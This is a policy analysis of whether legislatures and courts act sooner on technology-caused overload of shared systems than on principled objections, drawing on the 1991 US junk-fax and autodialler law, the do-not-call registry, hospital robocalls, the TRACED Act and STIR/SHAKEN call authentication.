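# Why institutions act on capacity harms before principled objections to new technology

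## Capacity harms, principled objections and how to compare them

When a new technology spreads, some people complain that machines place so many calls, send so many messages or file so many forms that a service everyone depends on slows down or stops. Others object on principle, for example because a company used their face, voice or phone number without asking, and a single use is enough to prompt the objection. Legislatures, courts, regulators and the companies that run shared networks receive both kinds of complaint and have to decide which to act on and when.

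The claim tested here is that these institutions act sooner on complaints about overload than on complaints that a technology is wrong. The claim is only about timing, so it doesn't imply that overload is more serious or that officials never act on principle. The evidence would count against it if principled objections regularly led to binding rules just as fast, or if the responses to overload were fast for another reason, such as deaths or large financial losses. The cases are junk faxes, robocalls, email spam, high-frequency trading, the current surge of AI-written requests to courts and agencies, and warnings about the most advanced AI systems. Human cloning, autonomous weapons and sexual deepfakes serve as a check because the objections to them were not based on volume.

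### Three kinds of complaint

A *capacity harm* is strain on, or stoppage of, a shared system that an institution must keep running, such as phone lines, mail servers, a stock exchange or a court's docket (its list of pending cases). This is a working term with no established use in law or political science. The closest published idea is in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026), which distinguishes two meanings of "scale". Sometimes "scale is more", and extra activity brings extra harm of the same sort. Sometimes "scale is different", and enough activity creates a new sort of harm. For example, a few sidewalk robots are annoying, but a large number could clog the sidewalks and change the character of a walkable neighbourhood. Capacity harm is narrower than "scale is different" because it covers only the cases where a shared system runs out of capacity.

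*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines a related term, "agentic flooding", as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents cause and that substantially strains the service. A capacity harm need not involve AI or government. The cause may be a fax machine or a trading program, and the strained system may belong to a private company.

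A *principled objection* is a complaint that a practice is wrong or unfair whatever its volume, for example because it violates consent, privacy, fairness or dignity. A *safety harm* is death, injury or serious loss that a technology causes, with or without overload. Safety harms need their own category because a law that follows a fatal accident is not evidence of how fast institutions respond to overload or unfairness, and careless sorting would count it as a response to one or the other.

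A complaint concerns a capacity harm if it would disappear were the system large enough. The same robots can prompt this kind of complaint and others. A sidewalk three times as wide would end the complaint about crowding, so that complaint concerns a capacity harm. The wider sidewalk would not resolve the complaint of a pedestrian whose ankle a robot has broken, which concerns a safety harm, or that of a pedestrian filmed by a robot without her consent, which is a principled objection.

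The question does not settle every case. McKenna and Hartzog discuss doorbell cameras with facial recognition. A handful of these cameras identify callers on a few doorsteps, but enough of them could come close to ending anonymity in any place visible to the public. The harm depends heavily on volume, yet no system is overloaded and adding capacity would not help. McKenna and Hartzog also cite a similar argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary hiring rule is a minor matter when one employer uses it, but can shut the same people out of work everywhere when it is built into software that most employers use. Such complaints belong with the principled objections because they are based on privacy or fairness, though the words "whatever its volume" fit them badly. It would also be reasonable to treat them as a separate class, and any case that includes one should note this.

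The existing theory closest to this claim comes from the philosopher Swierstra (2015), in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts*. He argues that policymakers and technology companies accept responsibility for "hard" impacts, meaning harms that can be counted, that nearly everyone agrees are harms, and that the technology directly caused, but dismiss other impacts as "soft". Capacity harms usually meet all three criteria, which is one reason to expect that institutions might act on them first. But most safety harms do too, so on Swierstra's account we would expect quick action on both. The claim about capacity is therefore more specific than his. He also warns that the line between hard and soft impacts is gradual and moves. Engineers and policymakers once accepted "unnatural" as a plain objection to a food but now barely react to it, while they have come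 to take sustainability more seriously. The question about system size avoids some of this problem because the answer does not depend on how seriously officials take a complaint.

### Why overload appears suddenly

Suppose an office can answer 200 letters a day. If 180 arrive each day, the office has no growing backlog and the public notices nothing. If 220 arrive, it falls behind by 20 letters a day. After 100 working days, 2,000 letters are waiting, and someone who writes in then waits ten working days before the staff reach the letter.

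If *A* letters arrive each day and an office can answer *C*, the backlog after *t* days is (*A* − *C*) × *t* when *A* is larger than *C*, and zero otherwise. Dividing the backlog by *C* gives the wait in days.

| Letters arriving per day | Added to the backlog per day | Waiting after 100 working days | Days of work waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 20 | 2,000 | 10 |
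| 240 | 40 | 4,000 | 20 |

The rise from 180 to 200 letters a day does not make the public wait, but another rise of the same size produces a two-week wait. Even if arrivals then fall back to 180, the office reduces the backlog by only 20 letters a day and needs another 100 working days to clear it.

Letters arrive unevenly, so short queues form even before average arrivals reach capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with a single clerk, random arrivals and random handling times, the average number of letters in the office is *r* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is arrivals divided by capacity. If capacity is 200 letters a day, a 10% rise in arrivals from 180 to 198 a day raises *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 and the average number of letters in the office from 9 to 99, an elevenfold increase.

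Schmitz and colleagues also count longer or more complicated requests as flooding, even if the number of requests does not rise. If each letter takes 25 percent longer to answer, the same staff can answer 160 a day instead of 200, so 180 arrivals leave 20 unanswered every day. The researchers add that many government services already run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal duties to keep overheads low. Such a service may have much less spare capacity than one that receives 180 letters a day and can answer 200.

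A principled objection has no such threshold, because the first person a robot films without consent has as good a complaint as the thousandth.

### Measuring response time

*Response time* is the time until the first *binding act*, meaning a law, rule, court order or enforced policy that people must obey. It can be measured from the first recorded complaint or from a triggering event, such as a market crash or a network outage. If people first object to a practice in 2000, a scandal breaks in 2008 and a law passes in 2010, the response time is ten years from the first complaint and two years from the scandal. A response time therefore means little unless its starting point is given.

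Counting the time to a response from the first complaint makes institutions look quicker to act on capacity harms. People can object on principle to a technology before it is built, but they can report an overload only after it happens, so the count for a principled objection often starts years earlier. Counting from an event can also mislead, because historians know which events led to laws and tend to pick those, leaving out scandals that led nowhere. Some principled objections have no event to count from.

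The choice of end point matters as much. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes an 1898 observation by Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, on the harmful effects of asbestos dust. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after this first clear warning of a safety harm. But it had imposed binding dust controls on asbestos factories in 1931, so the response time as defined here is 33 years. Response time measures only how soon the first binding act came, and that act may be weak.

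Hearings and proposals do not count as action when measuring how long an institution took to respond, because they don't require anyone to do anything differently. Legislators can hold a hearing within weeks of almost any scandal, and many bills die. If such steps counted, nearly every response would look quick. Guidelines and voluntary commitments don't count either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their more capable models, but most such risk management remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. A private rule can count if it is binding. For example, if a network operator disconnects customers who break its policy, those customers must obey or go elsewhere.

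One law often rests on several kinds of complaint. The drafters of a statute on unwanted calls may cite blocked lines, invaded privacy and fraud, and the legislators who vote for it may care about different ones. Whether the result is "really" a capacity law has no good answer, so the cases sort arguments instead, by recording who complained of what, when, and which complaints lawmakers or judges gave as their reasons. The most useful laws are those where people had raised only one of the complaints for some time. If a principled objection got nowhere for years and a law followed soon after people began to complain of overload as well, that supports the claim. If people raised both complaints from the start, the law's date is very weak evidence about the effect of either. Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of motive, since advocates tend to choose the argument they expect to work.

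### Why timing matters

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what is known as the *Collingridge dilemma* in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people could easily change a technology, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and control is slow and expensive. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes the choice for governments as one between under-regulating a new field, which may expose citizens to risk, and over-regulating it, which may limit innovation or drive it abroad.

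Collingridge proposed several remedies for the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on any one of them, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling (2018) list these remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and find that scholars cite the dilemma more often than they engage with the arguments around it.

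History also does not bear out the dilemma in its most extreme form, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Regulators did make manufacturers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Advocates of control often lost at first, then gained ground as the activity grew, because opponents could no longer say it was too small to matter. This only partly supports the claim under test. Growth helped, as the claim implies, but the harm was pollution, which endangers health and need not overload any service. Perhaps growth speeds up action on every kind of complaint, which would explain some of the apparent advantage of capacity harms.

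The *pacing problem* is the related idea that law lags behind innovation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) cite the legal scholar Gary Marchant for the idea and describe the lag as a gap between the speed of industry laboratories and that of politics and bureaucracy. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers in this position must either regulate without enough facts or do nothing. The pacing problem overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, and an online commentary from the Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), treats the dilemma as in a sense just the pacing problem in other words. But a parliament that could legislate overnight would escape the pacing problem and still not know, in the early years, what to legislate against. Bengio and colleagues describe how this lack of knowledge creates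 an "evidence dilemma" over general-purpose AI, in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Capacity harms come, almost by definition, from heavy use. Institutions that wait for them will act after the technology has spread, when Collingridge would expect it to be hardest to control. People can raise principled objections much earlier, sometimes before anyone has sold a product, when the technology is still easy to change. But officials then have little to weigh against the costs of acting. The European Environment Agency observed that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. Some of the harms that early objectors fear also never happen, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

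## Junk faxes and automatic diallers: the US law of 1991

In the late 1980s, fax machines and automatic diallers let American advertisers reach thousands of strangers a day cheaply. A fax machine sent a page over a telephone line to another fax machine, which printed it. An automatic dialler, or autodialler, rang one number after another and usually played a recorded message to whoever answered. Recipients complained that the machines blocked their lines, cost them money and invaded their privacy, and in December 1991 Congress restricted both in a single statute.

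People were making all of these complaints at once. The committee reports and two later court cases are therefore better evidence than the statute's date, because they link particular complaints to particular rules.

### How the machines burdened other people

A fax machine accepted and printed every message that arrived on its line. In its report on the *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act*, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (1991) objected that this made recipients pay for other people's advertising. Advertisements sent by post cost the recipient nothing, but the owner of a fax machine supplied the paper. According to Hurwitz (2018), in *Telemarketing, Technology, and the Regulation of Private Speech*, most machines of the period used expensive rolls of heat-sensitive paper. An industry lobbyist put the cost at 3 cents a page, and Time magazine at up to 10 cents.

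The committee also objected that an incoming advertisement kept the machine busy, and only the most expensive models could handle more than one message at once. If a page takes 35 seconds, a hundred one-page advertisements occupy a machine for nearly an hour and, at 10 cents a sheet, cost its owner $10. A customer who tries to fax an order during that hour gets an engaged tone.

The lobbyist, Bill McCue, had experienced this himself. In *Time to Face Fax, 'Guru' Says*, a newspaper interview of May 1989, he told La Ganga that an advertiser's faulty system had sent him the same advertisement every nine minutes one night that January. By half past eight the next morning, there were 56 pages in the tray. He could not switch the machine off because his business needed it. He still thought that recipients could settle such matters themselves, and that legislators had found only "isolated horror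 stories".

Telemarketers often programmed autodiallers to call numbers in sequence, so a machine could engage every line of a business whose numbers were consecutive. The sequences also included the emergency lines of hospitals, fire stations and police stations. The machines were also slow to release a line. Some older telephone exchanges kept a call connected until both sides had hung up, as Hurwitz explains, and a machine could not detect that the other person had hung up until it received a signal from the network, which could take up to 32 seconds. Some systems held the line until the recording ended.

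The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (1991), in its report on the *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, cited an estimate that more than 180,000 solicitors used automatic diallers to call over 7 million Americans a day. The committee had also collected accounts of people who tried to call for help and found a recording still on the line. These capacity harms threatened to become safety harms, though the report does not mention a death.

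### State laws and the governor's fax machine

The states acted before Congress. By 1991, 18 states prohibited automatic dialling and recorded messages for commercial solicitation and another 23 restricted them, according to the House committee. Maine's legislators gave their reason in the title of a 1990 law, *An Act to Protect Consumer Privacy by Regulating Automated Telephone Solicitations*. Massachusetts kept a register of people who refused recorded sales calls, which listed about 250,000 numbers, or a tenth of the state's residential lines.

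Fewer states had dealt with faxes. Connecticut passed the first ban in May 1989. According to Tech Monitor's *Illegal to send unsolicited facsimile message in Connecticut*, a sender there would owe $200 or the victim's actual damages, whichever was greater. Maryland soon had a ban too. Time also listed Florida and Oregon, which the House committee left out. The committee reported similar bills pending in about half the states.

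Tech Monitor also reported that the governor was undecided about that law until lobbyists for the fax advertisers jammed his own fax machine with their appeals and kept an important message from getting through. The jam very probably happened. McCue opposed the law and had good reason to deny the story, but when La Ganga asked him about it within days of the signing, he said only that it "was not appropriate" for opponents of the bill to attack the governor's machine. He added that the faxes were "the voice of the people" and therefore not junk. The governor's motive is less certain, because neither account quotes him. The jam can explain at most his signature, since the legislature had already passed the bill.

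State laws could not reach calls from other states, and telemarketers rerouted their calls to take advantage of this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, had examined unsolicited calls in 1980 and 1986 and both times decided to do nothing. The House passed a bill in the 1989–1990 Congress, but the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

### What Congress enacted

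The House approved the next attempt without dissent, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Curbs on Telemarketing, ‘Junk Fax’ Ads Near Passage*, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 20 December 1991. His administration had opposed the bill as a threat to legitimate business, but in his *Statement Signing Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991) he praised its purpose, which he described as protecting telephone users' privacy.

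The *Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* opens with 15 findings, which give Congress's formal reasons for acting. Six mention privacy. Only one mentions a blocked line, stating that unrestricted telemarketing can be "an intrusive invasion of privacy" and, when it seizes an emergency line, a risk to public safety. None mentions faxes, although the fax ban is among the Act's strictest rules.

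The committee reports fill part of this gap. The table sets the main rules beside the arguments that the two committees gave for them.

| Rule in the 1991 Act | Main argument in the committee reports | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No autodialled or artificial-voice calls to emergency lines | The machine blocks a line that someone may need urgently | Capacity and safety |
| No such calls to mobile phones or pagers without consent | The owner pays for the call | Cost |
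| No autodialling that engages two or more lines of a business at once | The business can't make or receive calls | Capacity |
| Recorded-message systems must release a line within five seconds of the network's signal | People who have hung up still cannot call out | Capacity and safety |
| No unsolicited fax advertisements | The recipient pays for the paper and loses the use of the machine | Cost and capacity |
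| No artificial or recorded voice to a home without consent, except in emergencies | The call intrudes on the home and the machine cannot respond to the person | Privacy |
| The FCC must write rules on sales calls by live callers | Residents do not want the calls | Privacy |

The Senate committee made a similar distinction when it stated the bill's purposes. It wanted to restrict automated calls to the home to protect privacy, and certain uses of fax machines and autodiallers to help interstate commerce. The House committee gave privacy as its bill's only purpose, although its discussion of faxes is entirely about cost and busy machines.

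The House committee also wrote that people objected to the "volume" of sales calls. By the test of system size, this complaint mostly belongs with the principled objections, even though "volume" suggests a capacity problem, because a second telephone line would not help a family that gets five sales calls during dinner.

Cost is harder to classify as either a capacity harm or a principled objection. A second fax machine would solve the problem of the engaged line, but its owner would still be paying to print the advertisements. Even the first unwanted page costs the recipient something, and the complaint that advertisers should pay for their own advertising is about fairness. But a few cents would hardly have troubled Congress if advertisers had sent only a few pages. Cost-shifting is therefore best treated as a principled objection that gains most of its force from the volume of faxes.

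Congress gave recipients a financial reason to enforce the fax and automated-call rules themselves. A recipient could sue in state court, where state law allowed it, for the actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever was greater. A judge could triple the sum if the sender had broken the law wilfully or knowingly. Suppose an advertiser faxed one page to 10,000 machines. At 10 cents a sheet, the recipients would lose $1,000 in total, and none would have much reason to sue over 10 cents. Under the Act, the advertiser could owe $5 million, or $15 million for a wilful violation.

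The rules on live sales calls were weaker. A resident could sue only after more than one unlawful call from the same company within 12 months, and the company had a defence if it had followed reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. Live callers could ring anyone who had not objected (opt-out), whereas fax advertisers needed permission first (opt-in). The Act mostly did not override state law, so states could keep stricter rules for calls and faxes within their borders.

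### Two challenges to the fax ban

Advertisers argued that the fax ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts protect advertising less than political speech. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Central Hudson* (1980), a government that restricts truthful advertising for something lawful must have a substantial interest in doing so. The restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. Later decisions softened the last requirement to a "reasonable fit" between the aim and the means.

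Destination Ventures, which had advertised its seminars for travel agents by fax, sued the FCC in 1993 together with several other businesses. It accepted that the government had a substantial interest in stopping advertisers from shifting their costs to consumers, but argued that a political fax or a prank uses just as much paper, so Congress had no good reason to single out advertisements. It also argued that the costs might be negligible and that better machines would soon remove them. One of the plaintiffs put the cost of paper at two and a half cents a page, and the FCC replied with news reports that gave figures from 3 to 40 cents.

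The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in *Destination Ventures, Ltd. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1995). Judge Fletcher wrote that Congress had aimed to stop advertisers from shifting their costs to recipients, so a rule confined to advertising fitted that aim. She judged the problem as it stood when Congress acted and declined to speculate about future machines. The case gives only modest support to cost-shifting as a legal argument, because the company had conceded that a few cents a page was enough to justify a limit on speech, which is the point a sceptic would most want to test.

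Seven years later a federal judge in Missouri did test whether the harm was real. The state's attorney general had sued two fax-advertising companies, and Judge Limbaugh held a two-day hearing, recorded in *Missouri ex rel. Nixon v. American Blast Fax, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2002). A fax-machine salesman estimated that receiving a page cost between 6½ and 17 cents, but he used list prices that few customers paid. The companies' expert estimated 2 to 3 cents. An insurance agent said that unwanted faxes tied up his lines and wasted his staff's time, but he could not put a figure on the loss or name any work he had lost. He had once received five to ten a day and now received one. Even ten, at half a minute each, would have tied up his line for only about five minutes a day.

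The clearest evidence of overload came from J2 Global Communications, a company that delivered faxes to its customers by email. It assigned between 2,000 and 100,000 fax numbers to a single connection with 24 channels. When an advertiser sent the same page to numbers in sequence, the faxes filled all 24 channels and other senders got a busy signal. The defence expert replied that J2 could fix this by strengthening its system. This argument against the ban had some force, but it also confirms that the harm came from limited capacity.

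Limbaugh struck the ban down. He had found very little about faxes in the committee reports, and complaints had risen despite the law. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Fax.com, Inc. v. Missouri*, he also thought Congress could have set up a national "no-fax" list, which would have restricted advertisers less.

The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed the district court in *Missouri ex rel. Nixon v. American Blast Fax, Inc.* (2003). Judge Murphy wrote that the government did not need statistical studies and could rely on anecdotes, history and common sense. In 1989 Congress had heard of an advertiser that could send 60,000 faxes a week, and evidence at the 2001 hearing suggested that unsolicited faxes could cost a recipient more than $100 a year. She concluded that the government had a substantial interest in preventing "cost shifting and interference", so her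 reasoning covered blocked machines as well as the cost of paper. She rejected an opt-out system because some recipients would always bear costs they had not agreed to, while advertisers could still ask for permission by post, by telephone or in their shops.

The cost-shifting argument worked well in court because a page costs the recipient the same whatever is printed on it, so judges could uphold the ban without deciding that fax advertisements were offensive or worthless. Murphy wrote that Congress was concerned with "the effect of the act of communicating" and not with the content. Arguments about the privacy of the home would have fitted poorly, since fax machines were mostly in offices. The ban still depended on what a fax said, because political and charitable faxes remained legal, so it was not content-neutral. The Senate committee had been able to claim content neutrality for its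 rule on recorded calls to homes, which as drafted also covered political and charitable messages.

Congress did not extend the fax ban to email, and it later loosened the ban. The Junk Fax Prevention Act of 2005 allows some unsolicited fax advertisements if they include an opt-out notice, as Judge Kavanaugh explained in *Bais Yaakov of Spring Valley, et al v. FCC, et al*. The ban also did not end junk faxes. In *Many offices and professionals see a rise in spam paper faxes*, Emanuel (2025) interviewed a pharmacy worker who still hears the fax machine every day.

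### How far the Act supports the claim

The fax ban came quickly. McCue dated the take-off of the fax market to 1986, when the price of a machine fell below $2,500. Connecticut banned junk faxes about three years later, and the federal government about five years later. Congress took 11 years to restrict unsolicited telephone calls, counting from the FCC's first review in 1980. People had already recorded their objections by then, but Congress acted only after long-distance rates had fallen by more than 40 percent, autodiallers had multiplied and the number of calls had grown enormously.

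That pattern fits the claim, but the details of the fax case do not fit it well. Legislators banned junk faxes before there was much evidence of overloaded machines. McCue complained that they often described the problem as a future one, and a Maryland official told Congress in 1989 that it was likely "to grow in scale". Legislators acted on a forecast of overload and on the unfairness of making people pay for unwanted advertisements. The Ninth Circuit then relied only on the cost argument to uphold the ban.

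The rule on recorded calls to homes counts more directly against the claim. Its main justification was privacy, and it became law on the same day as the rules about blocked lines. It was also a strong rule, which the FCC later applied to robocalls and AI-generated voices. Hurwitz argues that the Act as a whole rested largely on the sanctity of the home, and that courts have generally upheld it for that reason. The two fax decisions are exceptions, but his account matches the findings and Bush's statement.

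The best evidence for the claim is that Congress treated live and recorded sales calls differently, although people disliked them almost equally. In a 1990 survey of 2,000 adults that the House committee cited, 70 percent found sales calls from a computer very annoying and 67 percent said the same of sales calls in general. Congress required consent for recorded calls and left live calls to the FCC. The Senate committee explained that a recording could not respond to the person who answered and that it filled up answering machines. It also called automated calls' failure to release the line one of the "principal reasons" why they were the greater nuisance. Two of these three reasons concern capacity, which suggests that blocked lines helped turn a privacy complaint about both kinds of call into a stricter rule for recorded ones.

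Industry opposition is another possible explanation. Telemarketing brought in an estimated $435 billion in sales in 1990, and most of the large firms used live callers. Their trade body, the Direct Marketing Association, did not oppose the limits on automated calls because its members did not make such calls. Congress could therefore restrict automated calls without industry opposition, whereas requiring consent for live calls would have threatened the industry's main business.

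## Robocalls since the 2003 do-not-call list

The 1991 Act allowed the FCC to set up a national list of people who did not want sales calls from live callers. In 1992 the FCC chose a weaker rule that required each company to keep its own list and stop calling anyone who asked. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, adopted a similar rule in 1995.

The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit explained why these company lists failed in *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004). Any seller could call any home once before the rule applied to it, so residents had to repeat their request to one seller after another, and many sellers ignored the requests. The court cited an FCC estimate that the number of calls rose fivefold between 1991 and 2003. The industry's own figure was 2.64 calls a week to the average consumer, or about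 137 a year.

### The national list and the two rulings against it

The FTC announced a single national list in December 2002. Residents could register a number once, by telephone or online, and most sellers then had three months to stop calling it. Charities and political campaigns could still call, as could companies that had done business with the resident in the past 18 months. The House voted 418 to 7 for fees to fund the list, according to Voteview's *108th Congress > House > Vote 25*, and the FCC adopted matching rules in June 2003. Registration opened on 27 June. In its Senate testimony, *The Status of the National Do Not Call Registry* (2003), the FTC reported that residents had registered more than 10 million numbers within three days and 51.5 million by 28 September.

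Enforcement was due to begin on 1 October. On 23 September, Judge Lee West in Oklahoma City ruled for the Direct Marketing Association, the trade body that had accepted the 1991 limits on automated calls. He held that Congress had given the power to run such a list to the FCC, not the FTC, as PBS (2003) reported. Two days later both houses passed *Public Law 108–82* (2003), which explicitly gave the FTC that power. The Senate voted 95–0 and the House 412–8, according to President George W. Bush's signing remarks in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2003). Bush signed the law on 29 September.

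By then a second judge, Judge Nottingham in Denver, had ruled that the list violated the First Amendment because it restricted sales calls but not calls from charities. Congress could not remove this objection by passing a statute. The order barred the FTC from enforcing the list, and it was unclear whether the FCC could still use the FTC's database. The Tenth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, and the FTC began taking complaints on 11 October, according to Stanford CIS (2003), a law school centre on internet policy. The court upheld the list in February 2004. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in October, according to *The Do-not-call List Controversy*.

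The reasons House members gave on 25 September were mostly about life at home (Congressional Record, 2003). Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, spoke of calls at mealtimes and of families wanting time together at the end of the day. Fred Upton described a call that had delayed his family's trip to the beach. Tauzin also mentioned answering machines full of sales messages, which is a small capacity harm, but more storage would not have resolved his main complaint. He told the House that it could now see "how fast this Congress is prepared to move" when 50 million people were angry.

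As in 1991, the complaint about calls at dinner was a principled objection, and Congress acted on it within two days of the Oklahoma ruling. That speed counts against the claim that institutions act on capacity harms first, but Congress could move so quickly because it was repairing an existing rule. The national list itself came 12 years after Congress had recorded the complaint and given the FCC the power to act on it, and in that time the number of calls had grown fivefold. This growth may have helped a privacy complaint in the same way that, if the claim is right, it helps complaints about overload.

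Registration also showed that 50 million people objected, and few principled objections to a technology have that many registered supporters. Industry opposition may have protected live callers from a stricter rule in 1991, but in 2003 only eight members of the House voted no, even though telemarketers warned that they might lay off up to half their employees.

### Why the appeals court upheld the list

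Judge Ebel, writing for the Tenth Circuit, applied the same *Central Hudson* test for advertising that courts had used for junk faxes. The government asserted two interests, privacy in the home and protection from fraudulent or abusive selling. Ebel found both substantial, relying on Supreme Court decisions that treat the home as a place where people need not listen to unwanted speech. The government did not assert an interest in keeping telephone lines free.

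The harder issue was the exemption for charities. Nottingham had accepted that the list might stop 40 to 60 percent of sales calls to the people on it, but he thought a charity's call disturbed a household just as much. He relied on a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Cincinnati from removing 62 commercial newspaper racks while leaving well over a thousand others on its pavements. Ebel replied that the do-not-call list covered a large share of the problem, since he estimated that telemarketers would otherwise call the registered numbers 6.85 billion times a year. He also accepted the government's evidence that sales calls were worse, because people expected calls from charities more and got fewer of them, and charities had more reason to stay on good terms with the people they called. Company lists had failed to stop unwanted sales calls, and there was no evidence that they had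 failed with charities.

Volume does appear in this reasoning, but only as a measure of how often a caller intrudes.

Ebel called the list "opt-in" because residents chose to join it. In this report's terms it is opt-out, since sellers may call until a resident objects. That design helped the list in court because it stopped only calls to people who had already refused them.

### Cheap calls and false numbers

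Do-not-call lists reduced calls from sellers who obeyed the law but did little about callers who could hide. Representative Steve Buyer told the House that a survey in Indiana, which had its own list, found that sales calls to registered homes fell from 12 a week to one.

Internet calling made it easy for callers to hide their identity. Software turns speech into packets of data, and a provider passes the call to the ordinary telephone network. The caller does not need a separate telephone line for each call, so one computer in any country can place many calls at once. The caller's side also supplies the number that appears on the recipient's screen. A business can use this honestly to show its main number when an employee calls from another line. But the telephone network had no general way to check the number, so fraudsters could display any number they liked, a practice known as spoofing.

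If a call costs a tenth of a cent, ten million calls cost $10,000. If one recipient in 200,000 then loses $500, the caller takes $25,000 from 50 victims. A person dialling 100 numbers a day would need 100,000 working days to make that many calls. At such prices it makes sense to call everyone, including people who have asked not to be called.

Hurwitz wrote that there were up to 4.2 billion robocalls a month in 2018, and that callers used technology to falsify or mask their identity in as many as 59 percent of them. He argued that the 1991 Act mainly burdened honest businesses, because people can't sue a caller they can't find. He added that newer diallers rarely hold a line for more than a few seconds if nobody answers. Blocked lines had therefore become less of a problem for households while the number of calls was rising.

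### Calls that blocked hospital lines

Robocalls still caused a capacity problem for hospitals. On 30 April 2018, Tufts Medical Center in Boston received more than 4,500 of them between about 9:30 and 11:30 in the morning, or about 38 a minute. Many played the same recording, in which a voice speaking Mandarin threatened to have people deported unless they gave their personal details. Taylor Lehmann, the hospital's chief information security officer, gave these figures to the Washington Post, whose article the Daily Herald reprinted as *Robocalls are overwhelming hospitals, threatening a new kind of health crisis* (2019). CBS News' *Report Says Robocalls Are Overwhelming Hospitals, Putting Patients' Lives On The Line* repeats the Post's figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

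The hospital's telephone company, Windstream, could not block the calls and blamed the hospital's older telephone system. Staff could not stop answering either, because a spoofed local number looks like a patient's and they can tell the difference only by picking up.

The Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa had the same problem at a slower pace. Its security chief, Dave Summitt, told a House committee in March 2019 that more than 6,600 calls in 90 days had displayed numbers that mimicked the centre's own, and he estimated that they had taken up 65 hours of staff time. That is about 73 calls a day at 35 seconds each, which wastes staff time but would not block a switchboard. Tufts is therefore a much stronger example of a capacity harm. The article reports no harm to patients at either hospital.

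Congress had already banned autodialled and recorded calls to emergency lines in 1991. The FCC relied on the 1991 rules when it fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida man, $120 million for nearly 100 million robocalls that had also interfered with hospital pagers. In 2018, the hospitals had no way to block such callers or identify them.

### The TRACED Act of 2019

Congress passed the *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (TRACED Act, 2019) 20 months after the Tufts calls. The House approved it 417 to 3 and the Senate by voice vote, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 151*. The President signed it on 30 December 2019.

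Before the TRACED Act, the FCC had to send a robocaller a formal citation and could then seek a penalty only for a later violation, within a year of it, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Summary of the Pallone-Thune TRACED Act*. The Act removed the citation step. For intentional violations, it also gave the FCC four years to act and allowed up to $10,000 on top of the ordinary penalty.

The Act also gave the FCC 18 months to make telephone companies authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks. Companies could not add a separate charge for this to customers' bills. Companies that relied on older equipment got a delay until someone developed a way to authenticate calls on it, and in the meantime they had to run programmes to keep illegal robocalls off their networks.

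The TRACED Act set up the Hospital Robocall Protection Group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Newly Enacted TRACED Act Targets Illegal Robocalls* describes it as an advisory committee to explore how telephone companies and governments could combat unlawful calls to hospitals. These calls were the clearest capacity harm of the period, but the Act's binding duties dealt with false numbers and unpunished callers, which troubled households as much as hospitals.

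This fits the claim poorly but doesn't refute it. Authenticated numbers would help hospitals too, and Frank Pallone, one of the two legislators after whom the Act is named, had called robocalls to hospitals "extremely dangerous". But complaints about blocked lines grew alongside the other complaints, rather than emerging after years of ineffective objections to nuisance calls. YouMail, a company that sells a call-blocking app, estimated 4.7 billion robocalls in May 2019, nearly twice the number two years earlier. The Act's date is therefore weak evidence about which complaint led Congress to act.

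### How STIR/SHAKEN signs and checks a call

The system that Congress required has the name STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. It lets a telephone company sign a call so that the company at the other end can check who vouched for the number. The FCC describes the process in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026):

1. The caller's telephone company decides how far it can vouch for the call and gives it a grade of A, B or C.
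2. The company writes a short data record containing the caller's number, the grade and its own name. It signs the record with a private key, a secret code that only it holds.
3. The signed record travels with the message that sets up the call, together with the location of a matching public key. Companies along the route pass it on.
4. The recipient's company fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the record. The company can use the result in deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

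The recipient's phone company also needs to know that the signer is a real phone company. An industry body therefore sets conditions for taking part, an administrator issues tokens to the companies that meet them, and 11 approved organisations issue digital certificates to the token holders. The certificates expire, so companies must keep proving they are entitled to them.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* show how many calls still carried a signature when they arrived. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects its figures from hundreds of telephone companies that use its products, so the data do not cover every call in the country.

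| Grade | What the caller's company vouches for | Share of calls, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 30.1% |
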